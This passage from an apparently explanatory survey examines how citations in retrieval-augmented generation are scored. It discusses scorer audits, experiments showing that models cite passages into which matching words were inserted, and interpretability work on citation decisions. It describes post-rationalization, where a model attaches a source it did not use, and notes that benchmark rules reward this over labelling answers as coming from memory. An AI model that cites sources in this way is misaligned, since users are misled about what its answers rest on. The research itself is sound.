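| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | not tested |

None of the eight automatic scorers stayed close to each dataset's best scorer on all four main datasets. The entailment model was the best on AttributedQA but hardly better than guessing on LFQA, and the ranking of the scorers largely reversed between those two datasets (rank correlation −0.64). When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, it scored on average 0.172 below the best scorer for that dataset.

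The length of the evidence may be part of the reason. The evidence averages 321 words on LFQA and 103 on AttributedQA. On HAGRID, which has long answers but short evidence, the same entailment model did best. Ding and colleagues point out that four datasets are too few to establish the cause. If length matters, ALCE's scores could be affected too, because a sentence there can cite up to three 100-word passages, which the grader processes as one text.

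TRUE was not among the eight scorers. The best evidence for it is still the human evaluation of ALCE, which covered ASQA and ELI5 but not QAMPARI. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. (A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.)

The audit also tested scorers on single sentences and didn't compare whole systems. A scorer that makes many mistakes can still rank two systems correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest when a training method changes the kind of text being scored, such as how many passages each sentence cites.

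Claude always did better than guessing, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the sentences. In a separate test on 160 sentences, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Many of the findings on commercial assistants depend on language models as judges, and agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right.

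### Citing a source the model did not use

Even a perfect entailment model would show only that a passage supports a sentence. The language model may have written the sentence from memory and then attached a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls this *post-rationalization*. It defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim.

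Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this fact. The text is identical whether the model read the fact or remembered it. Wallat and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of post-rationalization that they could observe, namely whether a few matching words are enough to attract a citation. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, on questions from Natural Questions:

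1. The model answered each question from five passages.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer and added it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage along with two others. The table covers only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the second answer:

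| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant passage that the first answer did not cite | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage that the first answer cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, so it doesn't support Wallat and colleagues' summary that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". Ordinary prompts contain no such altered passages. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so a citation to an altered passage could appear alongside faithful ones.

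Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test but allowed only one citation per sentence. They added four words from the answer to a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. The model could then cite the altered passage only by dropping another source. Qwen2.5-7B switched its citation to the altered passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia.

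They also checked how often the model cited the same passages without the added words. For passages that the first answer had cited for another sentence, this rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. The answer to the altered prompt still cited these passages somewhere in 79–90% of cases, but given the 100% baseline, that is not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

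The same experiment included three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, they switched to the altered passage in 12.8–14.7% of cases, about as often as the original model. None improved significantly on any dataset, and one, R-Search, was significantly worse on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). Khan and Bhuyan could probably have detected a change of 7 points but not a much smaller one. The agents had to answer from fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

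Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but switched its citation from an article on Ledger to the plot of a Batman television episode. The Ledger article was still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and attached the wrong citation number. Another possibility, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, is that a model told to use only the passages may treat the added words as evidence.

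The Batman passage doesn't support the sentence even with the four extra words, so citing it is an attribution hallucination that a good entailment model should catch. The tests therefore show how easily a model can pick a wrong source, but not how often it cites a right source that it never used.

### How one model decides to cite

Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions from PopQA, each with a single document. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and in the other it contained an unrelated fact. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information taken from it.

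They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. After the answer word, the model's next token is usually either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. Let $d$ be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

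If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after the patch (invented values), the copied part accounts for half of the difference.

The decision seemed to depend heavily on matching names. Early layers of the model marked "Uganda" when it appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers carried this signal forward. The model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

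Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed how correct the answers were. Weakening a more strictly selected set of parts by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to unrelated documents, with a small loss of correctness. So at least in this model, citation scores could rise substantially with hardly any change in what the answers claim.

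The evidence for name matching is limited because the unrelated documents were about other things, so the model could probably tell the two kinds of document apart by a shared name alone. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they can't say whether it came from the document or from memory. They studied only one small model.

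### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

Attribution hallucination, as Li and colleagues define it, does not depend on whether the model used the cited passage. "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup [1]" has a source that supports it, even if the model never used passage 1. Generation hallucination is a separate matter, since a model that faithfully follows passage 4 will repeat the passage's error about Spain, while a model that relies on memory might avoid it.

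A user who wants to check the sentence on Mexico also needs only support from the cited passage. The passage contains the fact, and it is equally good evidence however the model arrived at the sentence. Similarly, a historian may remember a date and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody would call the footnote misleading. On this view, post-hoc citation is acceptable, although Wallat and colleagues consider it unfaithful by design.

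Wallat and colleagues are concerned about users who can't check answers so easily, since legal and medical documents are often long and complex. They want these users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which works only if the answer depends on those sources. If a model answers a medical question from memory and then adds a citation to a respected journal, the answer is only as reliable as the model's memory.

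The difference is clear when a model's memory conflicts with its source. FIFA chose Colombia to host the 1986 World Cup, but Colombia withdrew and Mexico replaced it. A model trained only on text written before the change might be given passage 1, which names Mexico as the host. It answers correctly if it uses the passage, but if it answers from memory and then cites the closest matching passage, it writes "Colombia hosted the 1986 World Cup [1]", which is both a generation hallucination and an attribution hallucination.

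When memory and source agree, a model gets the same scores whether it answers from one or the other. They probably agree on most questions in ASQA and QAMPARI, because the passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and most language models train on Wikipedia. A high citation F1 there may therefore overstate how well a model will handle a medical guideline that has changed since its training. Current assistants clearly do use sources when they have nothing to remember, since web search greatly improved their accuracy on the day's news in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, but that is an easier test than a source that contradicts an outdated memory.

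A benchmark could create such conflicts deliberately, for example by replacing "Mexico" with "Colombia" in passage 1 and counting how often the model still answers "Mexico" and cites that passage. Ordinary entailment scoring would catch these citations. Wallat and colleagues also suggest that models should list "model memory" as the source when they answer from it. Under ALCE's rules, a sentence labelled this way would have a citation recall of 0, so the model would score better by attaching a passage it had not used.
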